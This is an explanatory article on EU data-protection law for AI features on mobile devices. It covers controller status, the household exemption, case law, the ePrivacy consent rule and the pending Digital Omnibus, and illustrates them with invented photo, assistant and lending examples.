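# Legal safeguards for personal data processed by AI on mobile devices

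## What phone AI does with personal data and which laws apply

Phones now use artificial intelligence (AI) models to sort photographs, transcribe speech, summarise messages, track sleep and answer questions about the owner's diary. Some models run on the phone, others run on a company's servers, and many features use both. Nearly all these models process information about people, often including people other than the owner, such as a friend in a photograph or a colleague who wrote an email.

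The main safeguard for personal data in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It has no chapter on phones or AI, so courts and regulators have had to apply its general rules on who is responsible for the use of personal data and what justifies that use. The ePrivacy Directive and the AI Act, which are also EU laws, add further duties, and countries outside the EU have taken other approaches. A person's protection depends largely on technical details, especially where the model runs and what the phone keeps or sends afterwards.

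### One request, start to finish

*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) uses a request much like "Get me ready for the three o'clock meeting and draft a follow-up email" as a worked example of how an assistant built into a phone or computer handles data.

The model that will write the answer has no information about the meeting, so the operating system (Android or iOS) has to collect material such as the calendar entry, recent emails from the people invited, and perhaps an unfinished document in a work folder. Phones have long asked for permission before an app reads the calendar or contacts, but that permission covers very little beyond the reading itself. Chung and Badhe point out that it does not stop an assistant from combining a calendar event with an email, storing a conclusion drawn from the two, and later putting that conclusion into a message.

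Next the software picks extracts from this material and joins them to the request. The combined text is the model's input, and what stays out of it matters as much as what goes in. Chung and Badhe designed a test for this stage. An auditor plants a made-up fact about medical leave in the owner's personal mail, which the assistant has no reason to open for a work meeting. If the fact turns up in the briefing, even in paraphrase, the assistant fails. (They specified the test but did not run it on any product.)

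A model then processes the input on the phone, in the cloud, or through a mix of both. In on-device processing, the model is stored on the phone and runs on its chips, so the input need not go to a server. Apple offers app makers such a model through a toolkit called Foundation Models, and Android does the same with Google's small Gemini Nano model through a system service called AICore. Storage and battery life limit how large these models can be. In cloud processing, the phone sends the input to a server, where a larger model runs and sends back the answer. Mixed processing uses the phone's own model where it is capable enough and sends the remaining work to a server. Apple built its own server system, Private Cloud Compute, for requests that the phone can't process itself.

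When a phone's AI processes a meeting note, it can leave behind a copied extract, a summary, an inferred fact about a member of staff, log entries, and an embedding, which is a list of numbers representing the text's meaning that the phone uses for search. Deleting the note does not necessarily delete any of these. Chung and Badhe treat them all as private information in their own right, rather than as harmless technical residue. Data can also leave the phone even if every model runs locally. A follow-up email carries them to its recipient, an error report may send them to the phone maker, and a cloud backup may copy the whole search index.

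Owners can find out only part of this from the makers' public documents. Chung and Badhe compared the documents on Foundation Models, Private Cloud Compute, AICore and Recall, a Microsoft feature for Windows computers that stores snapshots of the screen. According to the documents for Private Cloud Compute and AICore, neither service keeps requests. That promise does not cover apps that call Gemini Nano, which gather their own material beforehand and may store the answer afterwards. The documents for all four products leave unclear what notice users get when the software calls an outside tool or sends data along another route. The comparison is limited because both authors work for Google, one of the companies reviewed. They also tested no devices, so it is better evidence of what the documents leave open than of how the products behave.

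Data protection authorities see a benefit in processing personal data on the phone. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, covers on-device AI in a chapter of its *TechSonar reports* (2024). Andy Goldstein, who wrote the chapter, notes that ideally the only copy of the data is on the device, and people can then agree or refuse to send it elsewhere. But Goldstein also warns that a phone can build a profile of its user locally, which someone may then pass to data brokers, and that an AI with access to everything stored on a device may process far more data than it needs. Users are also largely responsible for security, on hardware with limited defences.

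Some models also learn on the phone. In federated learning, many phones each train a copy of a shared model on their own data and send back only the changes to the model, so the raw messages or photos stay on the phone.

### Three invented examples

Three made-up features, none of them a real product, give the legal rules something to bite on.

In the photo example, a phone searches its owner's picture gallery for faces while it charges overnight. A model on the phone turns each face into a string of numbers, called a face template, and groups similar templates. The owner types a name under each group. The templates, groups and names stay on the phone, cloud backup is off, and the phone maker receives nothing. The people in the pictures, including children at a birthday party, do not know about the processing.

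In the assistant example, the phone maker supplies an assistant that reads the owner's messages and calendar. A small model on the phone answers easy questions, such as when the dentist's appointment is. For harder requests, such as looking through messages about the family holiday and suggesting dates that suit everybody, the phone sends the request and the relevant messages to a larger model on servers that the phone maker rents from a cloud company. Other people wrote many of those messages, and one mentions an illness.

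In the lending example, people apply for small loans through an app. The lender asks for access to the phone's list of installed apps and location history, and to the applicant's bank transactions. A model on the lender's server uses this data to score how likely the applicant is to repay. If the score is below a fixed cut-off, the app refuses the loan within seconds and no employee looks at the case. Staff decide the remaining applications and can see the score when they do.

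### The vocabulary of the GDPR

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, whom the GDPR calls the data subject. A working paper in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) restates the test for whether a person is identifiable, under which one must take into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, directly or indirectly. The data need not include a name. A loan score tied to an account number is personal data, and so is a face template that the phone's owner has labelled "Grandma". An embedding of a message about a named colleague very probably is too, even though it looks unreadable.

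Processing means practically anything one can do with personal data, including collecting, storing, combining, sending and erasing it. The definition does not depend on where the work happens or whether a person sees the result, so a phone that groups faces overnight processes personal data even though no data leaves the device. The GDPR may still not apply to that processing, because its household exemption excludes what people do for purely personal or household purposes.

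A party's duties depend on its role. The controller decides why and how to process the data and bears most of the obligations. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and on its instructions. In the assistant example, the phone maker is the controller of the step in which the assistant reads messages and sends some of them to a server, because it decided that the assistant should do this. The cloud company is a processor as long as it only runs the model as instructed. The lender is clearly a controller. The photo example is harder to classify because the phone maker designed the feature but never receives the data.

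Profiling is automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health, reliability, interests or finances. The loan score is a clear example. An assistant that infers from a string of messages that the owner is looking for a new job is also profiling, even though nobody asked it for an assessment. Grouping faces probably is not profiling, since it sorts pictures without evaluating the people in them. Profiling is generally lawful, but the GDPR places special limits on some fully automated decisions, probably including the lender's instant refusals.

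Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a controller needs one of six legal bases for everything it does with personal data: the person's consent; the need to perform a contract with that person; a legal obligation; the protection of someone's vital interests; a task in the public interest; or the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the person's own interests outweigh them. Phone features mostly rely on consent, contract or legitimate interests. A lender that must check identity papers under anti-money-laundering law can rely on legal obligation for that step, but it needs another basis for reading the list of installed apps. For special category data, such as the illness mentioned in the family messages, the controller must also satisfy the stricter Article 9.

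Having a legal basis does not release a controller from the principles in Article 5, which apply to all processing under the GDPR:

- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: have a legal basis, treat people fairly and tell them what happens to their data.
- Purpose limitation: collect data for a stated purpose and do not reuse them for an incompatible one.
- Data minimisation: use no more data than the purpose needs.
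- Accuracy: keep the data correct.
- Storage limitation: do not keep data in identifiable form longer than the purpose needs.
- Integrity and confidentiality: guard the data against loss and unauthorised access.
- Accountability: be able to prove compliance with the other six.

### The three EU laws

The GDPR governs the processing of personal data, whatever the technology. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 governs the privacy of electronic communications. Its Article 5(3), the terminal equipment rule, requires consent, with some exceptions, before anyone stores or reads information on a user's device. The AI Act of 2024 governs AI systems and sets duties for their makers and users according to the risk the systems pose.

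The laws apply at the same time. When the lending app reads the list of installed apps, the lender must comply with the terminal equipment rule for reading the list and with the GDPR for what it does with the list. The AI Act covers the scoring model.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is revising all three laws. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a single bill, the Digital Omnibus, to amend the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive and several other digital laws. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists it as COM(2025) 837. A companion bill amending only the AI Act passed quickly and was law by mid-July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), a hostile account from a network of European digital rights groups. The bill on the GDPR and ePrivacy has moved much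 more slowly.

Most of the dispute was over the definition of personal data. The Commission wanted information not to count as personal data for a company that cannot itself identify the person, even if someone else could. This could have been a large change for phones, because a cloud company that received assistant requests without names or account details might have argued that it held no personal data and so had no duties under the GDPR. The EU's data protection authorities objected, and member states opposed the change from February 2026 on (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). An early compromise text in the Council, where member state governments negotiate, also appeared to drop the Commission's changes to the rules on automated decisions, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

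EU governments had planned to settle their position at the end of June, but the item was taken off the agenda after Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by the industry association AAVIT, which welcomed the delay. The governments reached agreement on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's announcement, *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against.

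The Council's text keeps the present definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers with codes. It would let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of their legitimate interests, though people could object. Rudl considers that basis shaky. The text also contains an exception for using sensitive data in biometric verification and in developing and running AI systems, to which the Council added safeguards, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). On cookies and the related terminal equipment rule, the governments rejected the Commission's plan for a single privacy setting, for instance in the browser, that websites would have to respect. They prefer to keep the ePrivacy Directive and add to its exceptions to consent.

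When the Council agreed its position, the European Parliament did not have one, and talks between the two cannot begin without it. Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees share the lead. In late June they published a joint draft that largely keeps the safeguards for individual rights and automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In March, Tar (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers target February 2027 for vote on digital simplification laws* that an internal timetable set a committee vote for February 2027, and in October Rudl still gave February as the target.

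That date now looks doubtful. On 7 December 2026 the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that negotiations in the Parliament had paused because of divisions inside the centre-right European People's Party, the Parliament's largest group. The federation is lobbying for its own amendments and has an interest in complaining of delay, but a pause would fit the bill's history so far. Until Parliament and Council agree on a text, the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive apply in their current wording.

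## Who is responsible when the data stay on the phone

If a phone processes personal data and nobody counts as a controller or a processor, the people it describes have nobody to ask for a copy or an erasure. The photo example comes close to this, because the owner is sorting family pictures at home, which the GDPR mostly exempts, and the phone maker can truthfully say that it has never received any facial data.

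### The household exemption

Under Article 2(2)(c), the GDPR does not apply when a natural person processes personal data in the course of a purely personal or household activity. Only a human being can use this exemption, so a company never benefits from it directly.

The household exemption dates from the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced. According to *Home is where the heart is* (van de Sloot, 2023), earlier laws had dealt with the few companies and agencies that could run computers. By the end of the 1980s individuals had computers and email too, and lawmakers thought that some small-scale processing at home could be exempt. The European Commission's first proposal gave a personal electronic diary and an address file as examples; correspondence was added late in the drafting. The Commission thought that private use was unlikely to invade anyone's privacy, and that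 a law protecting private life should not itself intrude on it. The drafters later changed key words, often without explanation. For instance, they replaced "purposes" with "activities", although purpose is central to the rest of data protection law.

Running face recognition across a whole photo library is quite different from keeping a diary. The Commission's worry about intrusion is still valid, since a family album is about as private as anything can be, but its assumption that private use does little harm is now less convincing. Van de Sloot asks whether the exemption should be revised, or even dropped, now that ordinary people can handle large amounts of sensitive data and publish them easily.

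Recital 18 (one of the numbered explanations at the head of the GDPR, which help courts to interpret it) adds social networking to the earlier examples of correspondence and address books, and excludes any activity connected with professional or commercial work. It also says that the GDPR still applies to controllers or processors that provide the means for household processing. The exemption therefore covers the person using a product but not the company behind it. In the assistant example, the owner who asks about the family holiday is exempt, but the phone maker that processes the messages on its servers is not.

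The proviso covers only *controllers or processors* that provide the means of processing, so a company is not covered just because it sells the means. Whether a company is a controller depends on Article 4(7), which defines the controller as whoever determines the purposes and means of the processing, alone or jointly with others.

### Where the Court of Justice drew the line

The EU Court of Justice reads the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish parish worker had built web pages on her home computer to help people preparing for confirmation. The pages described 18 colleagues, with names, hobbies and some telephone numbers, and mentioned that one had hurt her foot and was working half-time. The Court held that the exemption covers activities in the course of private or family life, which clearly do not include publishing data on the internet for an indefinite number of people.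 It took the same view in *Buivids* (2019), where a man had filmed officers in a Latvian police station and put the video on YouTube.

In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech homeowner whose family had suffered several attacks fixed a camera under the eaves of his house. It filmed his own entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite, and recorded onto a hard disk in a continuous loop. When someone broke a window with a catapult, he gave the footage to the police. The Court held that running a camera that covers public space, even partly, is not a purely personal or household activity, because the camera points outwards from the private setting. It added that his interest in protecting his property and family might still justify the filming. Processing that falls outside the household exemption is therefore subject to the GDPR but can still be lawful.

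*Ryneš* is the more important judgment for on-device processing. Ryneš stored the footage on a disk in his own house and nobody watched it live, but the Court held that the household exemption did not apply because of where the camera pointed. On the same reasoning, a phone on a windowsill that recognises passers-by would probably fall outside the exemption even if it were offline and stored every face template in its own memory.

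Ordinary pictures are more likely to be exempt. In its guidelines on video devices, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, treats a tourist who films a holiday on a phone and shows the result to friends and family as exempt. The owner in the photo example seems to be in the same position, typing names under faces much as people used to write them on the backs of prints. The owner would lose the exemption by posting the labelled album publicly. A nursery worker who used the same feature to sort pictures for the nursery's newsletter would not be exempt at all.

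### Can a maker that never receives the data be a controller?

The usual view is that a company selling a device on which all the processing happens locally is not a controller, any more than a firm that sells filing cabinets is. The only possible controller is then the user, and if the user is exempt, there is no controller. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, has taken a similar position on unlocking a phone by fingerprint or face. It treats this as exempt private use, provided that the owner alone decides to use it and the biometric template stays locked inside the phone. But that case concerns the owner's own face, while the photo example involves other people's.

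Dahi and Corrales Compagnucci (2022), in *Device Manufacturers as Controllers*, argue that the usual view of who counts as a controller is narrower than the GDPR's definition. They argue that the maker of a smart device may often have enough influence over the processing to be a controller, even if all of it happens on the device and the maker processes nothing. They cite the Court's case law and decisions of supervisory authorities in support.

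The photo example shows why it is tempting to hold the phone maker responsible. The owner only typed some names, while the maker decided that the phone would look for faces, which model it would use, what a face template would contain, when the search would run, how long the results would be kept, and whether the owner could turn the search off in the settings.

The Court's judgments on joint control considerably strengthen the argument. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German education company ran a fan page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company only anonymous statistics, so the company never saw any personal data. The Court still held that the company was a joint controller, and said that joint controllers need not each have access to the data. By creating the page, the company had given Facebook the opportunity to place the cookies, and by choosing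 filters such as age or location, it had influenced whose data Facebook processed for the statistics.

A month later, the Court decided *Jehovan todistajat*, a case about Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland who preached from door to door and took notes on the people they visited, including their beliefs and family circumstances, as an aid to memory. The Court refused the members the household exemption because preaching to strangers extends beyond a person's private life. It also held that their religious community could be a joint controller because it organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching, even without access to the notes or proof that it had given written instructions about them.

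In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothes shop had built Facebook's "Like" button into its website, which caused visitors' browsers to send data to Facebook whether or not they clicked the button. The Court held that the shop was a joint controller for collecting and transmitting the data, because it had made both possible and gained publicity from them, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. The Court thus decides who is a controller separately for each operation, which matters for features that run partly on the phone and partly elsewhere.

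After these judgments, never seeing the data is not a complete defence. Two later judgments are closer to a phone maker's situation. In 2023 the Court considered a Lithuanian COVID-19 app that a company had developed for a public health authority. It held that a body that commissions an app and takes part in determining its purposes and means can be a controller without processing any data itself. In 2024 it held that IAB Europe, an advertising industry association, could be a joint controller because of the standard it had written for recording users' consent, although its members did the processing.

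Regulators apply the same doctrine to phone apps. In October 2026 Norway's data protection authority fined the advertising company Xandr €8.6 million over data about users of the dating app Grindr. It treated Xandr as a joint controller and held that Xandr should have checked for itself whether the consent Grindr collected was valid, according to the summary that Europrivacy (2026) reposted. However, Xandr did process the users' data, and the main objections to Dahi and Corrales Compagnucci rest on that difference.

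In *Wirtschaftsakademie* and *Fashion ID*, the party without access had made it possible for data to reach a company. In the Jehovah's Witnesses case, an organisation was using its members to approach strangers. In the photo example, the data stay on the phone and serve no organisation's activity. One can accept everything the Court said about access and still think that a private album has no controller, because nobody is using it for any purpose beyond helping the owner find a picture.

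The owner's exemption does not settle this objection. The EU's advisory bodies on data protection have long held that a user's exemption does not change a joint controller's status. Van de Sloot finds that understandable, since companies such as social networks process the data for their own interests. That reasoning is harder to apply to a phone maker that receives no data. The Court's wording in the Jehovah's Witnesses case also refers to someone who influences the processing *for their own purposes*. The maker does want to sell phones, and in *Fashion ID* the Court accepted a commercial benefit as sufficient. But that benefit came from transmitting the data, whereas a phone maker earns the same however many faces a phone groups.

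Recital 78 is also a difficulty for Dahi and Corrales Compagnucci. Under it, producers of products and applications "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account when they design them. Lawmakers would have little need to encourage producers if designing a product already made them controllers. A defender of the thesis can reply that the recital is about makers of general tools, such as database software, whose customers choose the purposes of the processing.

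The most practical objection to treating the maker as a controller concerns Article 9. Face templates used to identify people are probably special category data, so the maker would need an Article 9 exception for every guest at the birthday party. Legitimate interests are not on the Article 9 list. Explicit consent is the obvious candidate, but the maker cannot ask the guests for it without first finding out who they are. A rule meant to protect the guests could therefore push the maker to collect more data about them, or to drop a feature that keeps data on the phone, where regulators generally want it. Access requests are less of a problem, because Article 11 does not oblige a controller to gather extra information just to identify people.

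In *Wirtschaftsakademie* the Court said that joint responsibility need not be equal, and that each party's share depends on the stage and degree of its involvement. A court could therefore hold a phone maker responsible for what it decided, such as default settings and retention periods, but not for whose faces are in the pictures. This would weaken most of the objections, but not the one about Article 9, which concerns whether the processing may take place at all.

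The thesis seems strongest where the maker keeps making decisions after the sale, for example by installing an update that starts estimating the ages of people in old pictures. It is weak for a tool that the owner starts, sees working and can stop. The photo feature falls in between, because it runs unprompted at night but serves only the owner. None of these judgments dealt with a device that keeps all its data local, so both sides are arguing by analogy.

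### Smart glasses as a test case

The EU's regulators returned to this question in 2026 because of glasses with built-in cameras, microphones and AI. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted on 13 October, covers the wearer, the producer and the provider of a linked app, any of whom may be a controller, alone or jointly, depending on who determines the purposes and means of processing.

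A person wearing smart glasses is exempt when sending a picture only to a friend or relative, or when using the glasses to translate in a private setting. The exemption does not cover public posts on social media, or professional or political use. In June, the G7 data protection authorities described the rules similarly in the CNIL's *Smart glasses Compendium of G7 data protection and privacy authorities approaches*, adding that a wearer who publishes recordings needs a legal basis for processing other people's data.

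The EDPB's discussion of producers and app providers starts from Recital 18 and gives the example of a wearer who asks about something in view. To answer, the provider of the AI function analyses a camera image that includes other people. The EDPB regards that provider as a controller, which must inform those people itself and should not rely on the wearer to do so. According to the EDPB's press release, producers and app providers that are controllers cannot transfer their obligations to users.

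Most of this applies to phones too, since Recital 18 and Article 4(7) do not depend on the type of device. The glasses are also partly phone accessories because they connect to the wearer's phone, often through an app, as the CNIL's *Smart glasses* (2026) explains. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, accepts that the questions extend beyond glasses, and its *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026) mentions smartphones, headphones and cars. Bitkom wants the law to give more weight to the difference between recording something and briefly processing it for a function. The difference affects the risk, but a phone that analyses a face and discards the image a second later has still processed personal data.

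The concern about hidden recording applies less easily to phones. The EDPB worries that people cannot tell smart glasses from ordinary eyewear, whereas they can see somebody holding up a phone. But guests who pose for a phone picture get no hint that software will measure their faces overnight.

The EDPB's statement does not settle the dispute about makers. In its example the provider itself processes the image, so the example does not cover a model that runs on the glasses or the phone and sends the provider nothing. Dahi and Corrales Compagnucci can still point out that the EDPB lists the producer among the possible controllers and does not make receiving data a condition. But the EDPB called its views preliminary, and its statements do not bind courts.

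### What a controller must build in

If the phone maker is a controller, it must meet all of a controller's duties under the GDPR, from establishing a legal basis for the processing to answering people's requests about their data. Two of these duties concern the design of the feature.

Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default. Under its first paragraph, the controller must take technical and organisational measures that put the data protection principles into practice, both when it decides how the processing will work and while the processing runs. The article gives pseudonymisation as an example. How far the controller must go depends on the state of the art, the cost, the nature of the processing and the risk to people. Under the second paragraph, the product should by default process only the data necessary for each purpose. This applies to the amount collected, the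 extent of the processing, the storage period and who can access the data.

For the photo feature, this would plausibly mean leaving face grouping off until the owner turns it on, deleting a template once the last picture of that person is gone, and not letting other apps read the groups. For the assistant, it would mean picking out the messages about holiday dates and leaving the one about the illness on the phone. In older advice on connected devices that the CNIL's compendium repeats, the EU authorities said raw sensor data should be deleted as soon as the software has extracted what it needs. A phone that has transcribed a voice message for the assistant could often delete its copy of the audio straight away.

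Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before the controller starts any processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people. The controller must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures it will take to address them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the data protection authority before going ahead. Article 35 expressly requires an assessment in some cases, including large-scale processing of special category data. One assessment can cover a set of similar operations, so a phone maker does not need one for each handset.

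The assistant in the example needs an assessment under almost any reading of the law. Its servers receive private messages from a great many people, some of the messages are about health, and most of the people who wrote them never chose to use the assistant. If the maker also controlled the photo feature, it would need an assessment for that too, because the feature involves face templates of millions of children and adults.

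Companies can be fined for neglecting these duties. In September 2026 Italy's authority fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over a database with records on about a million patients, according to the same collection of summaries at Europrivacy. IQVIA had claimed that the records were anonymous, but each patient had a permanent code that made it possible to follow individuals over time and potentially identify them. The authority found breaches of both articles, among others, and IQVIA had done no impact assessment. A phone maker that collects assistant logs under a device number instead of a name could easily make the same mistake.

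### The gap for manufacturers

Article 25 binds controllers, so a manufacturer that is not a controller has no duty under it. Recital 78 only encourages manufacturers to consider data protection when they design products. The nursery in the earlier example would therefore be responsible for a face-grouping feature that it cannot redesign, while the company that could redesign it would have no responsibility under Article 25. Article 58 lets supervisory authorities order controllers and processors to hand over information, so a manufacturer that is neither could also decline to explain how its templates work.

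Germany's data protection authorities have wanted to close this gap since 2019. They propose making manufacturers and providers responsible for building in privacy at the design stage, according to Inside Privacy's *German government proposes GDPR reform to shift responsibility to manufacturers*. They argue partly that the GDPR is inconsistent with EU laws on product security and AI, which already put duties on the companies that make products. The Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, the federation of German consumer organisations, has drafted amendments to the Digital Omnibus that would make manufacturers accountable for data protection by design.

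Member state governments have discussed a more modest change. In April 2026 the Council's Presidency, the member state that chairs its meetings, proposed adding processors to both paragraphs of Article 25. According to its explanatory note in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), giving processors their own design duty would simplify their contracts with controllers. The controller would remain solely responsible for deciding on purposes and means. The Council's compromise text of 21 May 2026 kept the idea but limited the new duty to the processor's own obligations. It would also replace the national lists of the kinds of processing that need an impact assessment with a single EU list, and introduce a common template for the assessments.

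This would only partly help with phones. The cloud company that runs the assistant's larger model would have its own design duty. The manufacturer in the photo example would have none if it is neither a controller nor a processor, and the wording proposed in April does not mention manufacturers. Both drafts predate the negotiating position that governments agreed in October. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) stresses that any line of that position may change before it becomes law.

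### Applying the tests to the photo and assistant examples

In the photo example, the owner is exempt and, on the usual view, the phone maker isn't a controller, so the parents of a child at the party have no GDPR claim against anyone. Dahi and Corrales Compagnucci would give them a claim against the maker, but a court that followed them would have to find a way around Article 9. Other rules, such as national laws on the use of a person's image, may still help the parents. The terminal equipment rule does not depend on anyone being a controller, but it protects the phone's user more than the people in the pictures.

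Small changes to the product would make a company legally responsible for at least some of the data. If the maker collected even a sample of templates to improve its model, it would be a controller for that collection. If the owner turned on cloud backup, the company storing the templates on its servers would be at least a processor.

Each step the assistant takes has to be assessed separately, as the Court did with the "Like" button. When the small model on the phone looks up the dentist's appointment, the owner is exempt and the maker's role is as contested as in the photo example. The case for calling the maker a controller is somewhat better here, because it decides which apps the assistant may read and wrote the software that determines whether a request is too hard for the phone. When that software sends the holiday messages to a server, the maker is clearly a controller, both for sending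 them and for what the larger model does with them on its behalf.

The owner's legal position can also change from one request to the next, even though the assistant looks the same. An owner who asks about the family holiday is exempt. If the same person then has the assistant summarise a client's complaint, the processing has a professional purpose, and the owner or the owner's employer becomes a controller for it.

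## Consent to read from and write to the phone

The parents in the photo example may have no GDPR claim, because a private album may have no controller. The terminal equipment rule, Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, applies to anyone who stores information on a device or reads it from there, whether or not they are a controller.

### What Article 5(3) requires

The current wording dates from 2009, and Baugh (2024) sets it out in a reply to an EDPB consultation. A company may store information on the phone, or access information already stored there, only if the user has consented after receiving clear and comprehensive information, including about the purposes. The rule does not apply to storage or access whose sole purpose is to transmit a communication over a network, or to what is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested, such as remembering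 what is in a shopping basket.

Unlike Article 6 of the GDPR, Article 5(3) does not include legitimate interests as a legal basis. In the lending example, the lender needs consent or an exception to read the list of installed apps, even if it could claim a legitimate interest in judging risk.

Consent, as in the GDPR, means a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the person's wishes. In *Planet49* (2019), a case about a lottery website that had ticked the box for advertising cookies in advance, the Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box does not produce consent. It also held that the rule applies whether or not the information is personal data. In December 2022 the CNIL fined Apple €8 million for using advertising identifiers on iPhones in France without first obtaining consent. The setting that allowed personalised adverts had been on by default.

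Consent under Article 5(3) must come from the phone's user or subscriber. Other people whose messages are on the phone cannot give or refuse consent under that article, so they depend on the GDPR for protection.

### The EDPB's test

The directive does not define "storing" or "gaining access", and lawmakers in 2009 were thinking mainly of cookies and spyware. The EDPB's *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023) apply the words to newer techniques. That version was a consultation draft, and the EDPB (2024) adopted the final version on 7 October 2024. LexisNexis' *EDPB’s final EU ePrivacy Article 5(3) ‘cookie rule’ Guidelines* (2024) found only limited differences between the two. The final version lists three elements instead of four, because it no longer lists a connection to a public communications network separately. Any phone with a mobile contract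 has such a connection anyway.

The first element, information, covers more than personal data. The EDPB relies on Recital 24 of the directive, which treats a device and everything stored on it as part of the user's private sphere. A virus invades that sphere even if it contains no personal data. It also doesn't matter who put the information there. An app needs consent to ask the operating system for a fixed hardware address, even though the manufacturer wrote the address into the device. An AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training, are therefore information, as are an embedding and the list of installed apps.

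The second is the terminal equipment of a subscriber or user, meaning a device that connects directly or indirectly to a public network. The EDPB's examples include smartphones, laptops, connected cars and smart glasses. The user need not own the device, so a phone supplied by an employer counts. A device does not count as terminal equipment for a communication that it only passes on unchanged. A phone that relays a signal from smart glasses would therefore be outside the rule in that role, unless it also ran a model on the pictures.

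The third is gaining access to information or storing it, and either is enough. A party gains access when it takes steps to obtain information from the device. It may do this by sending the device an instruction, or by distributing software that later contacts a server by itself. One party may give the instruction and another receive the data, as when an app's code sends usage data to an outside analytics company.

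Storage means placing information on any physical medium in the device, including its working memory, for any length of time and in any quantity. If a company's software makes the phone generate and save information, the EDPB treats the company as having initiated the storage.

The guidelines' passage on local processing is the most relevant to on-device AI. Some software computes a result on the device and makes it available to others, for instance through a browser function that websites can call. Once an outside party can obtain the result, for example because the software sends it to a server, that party has gained access to stored information, even though the phone produced the result. According to a commentary that Mondaq (2023) published and later corrected for the final version, the rule applies only if the information leaves the device, so it does not cover an app that uses information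 only internally.

That limit applies to access but not to storage, which makes the photo example awkward. The phone maker's software instructs the phone to create and save face templates, so on a literal reading the maker stores information on the owner's device every night, although it never receives any. The maker could answer that the software saves the templates for the owner, much as a camera app saves pictures. This dispute doesn't matter if the owner turned face grouping on, because the templates are then necessary for something the owner explicitly requested. The maker's case is harder if the feature was already on when the owner bought the phone.

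### Is this reading too wide?

The commentary on Mondaq objects mainly to the inclusion of working memory. If holding data there for a moment counts as storage, nearly everything that an app or browser displays is stored, including an ordinary banner advert. Hardly any unrequested content can be strictly necessary for a service the user requested, so the exceptions to consent would rarely apply. The EDPB is targeting tracking, but Article 5(3) does not mention tracking, and its wording does not stop the same reading from covering harmless content.

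The commentary also questions whether the EDPB should interpret the directive at all. In some member states, data protection authorities do not enforce the ePrivacy Directive, so they are in effect telling other regulators, such as telecoms authorities, how to interpret a law that those regulators enforce. Companies seem to have had similar concerns about the draft. The law firm Keller and Heckman (2024) raised them in a consultation response for organisations that did not want to be singled out.

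The EDPB's reply can be inferred from the guidelines. Lawmakers chose the word "information" over "personal data", and the Court confirmed its wide meaning in *Planet49*. Uncertainty about the rule's scope had also given companies a reason to invent tracking methods that avoid cookies. The guidelines cover only what falls within the rule and leave the exceptions to separate guidance from 2012, so an operation within the rule does not always need consent.

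This is convincing on "information", where a judgment supports it. It is weaker on working memory, because the two exceptions are so narrow that a wide scope nearly always leads to a consent request. The problem is smaller than it looks for on-device AI, because a model that loads a message into memory to answer the owner's question is providing a service the owner requested. The difficult cases are features that nobody requested, which are increasingly common on phones.

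### Three operations under the rule

#### Installing a model with an update

Putting a model file on a phone counts as storing information. If the owner turns on offline translation and the phone then downloads a translation model, the second exception applies. If a system update brings a model for features the owner has never used, no exception seems to apply, and the phone maker should ask for consent first. Read literally, the rule also covers almost any other unrequested change to a phone's software, since that is storage too.

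The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns computers. In May 2026 Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist and lawyer who campaigns on privacy, published *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* (That Privacy Guy, 2026). The 4 GB file contained the weights of Gemini Nano, which Android phones also use. When Hanff tested a new Chrome profile on an Apple computer in April, the browser downloaded the file within 14 minutes without any action by the user, according to SC Media. Quartz (2026) reported that Chrome did not ask for consent and that, if the user deleted the file, Chrome treated this as a temporary error and downloaded it again. TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* also found that Chrome installs the model on qualifying desktop computers without asking.

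Google said that the model supports features such as scam detection. According to a later post on That Privacy Guy, Parisa Tabriz, who runs Chrome at Google, replied that users could opt out. *Google quietly rewrote Chrome’s AI documentation* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that Google updated its help page in August to explain the downloads and the 20 GB of free disk space they require. *Google révèle discrètement la vérité sur les téléchargements de l’IA embarquée* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) reports that the new documentation also includes instructions for turning the downloads off.

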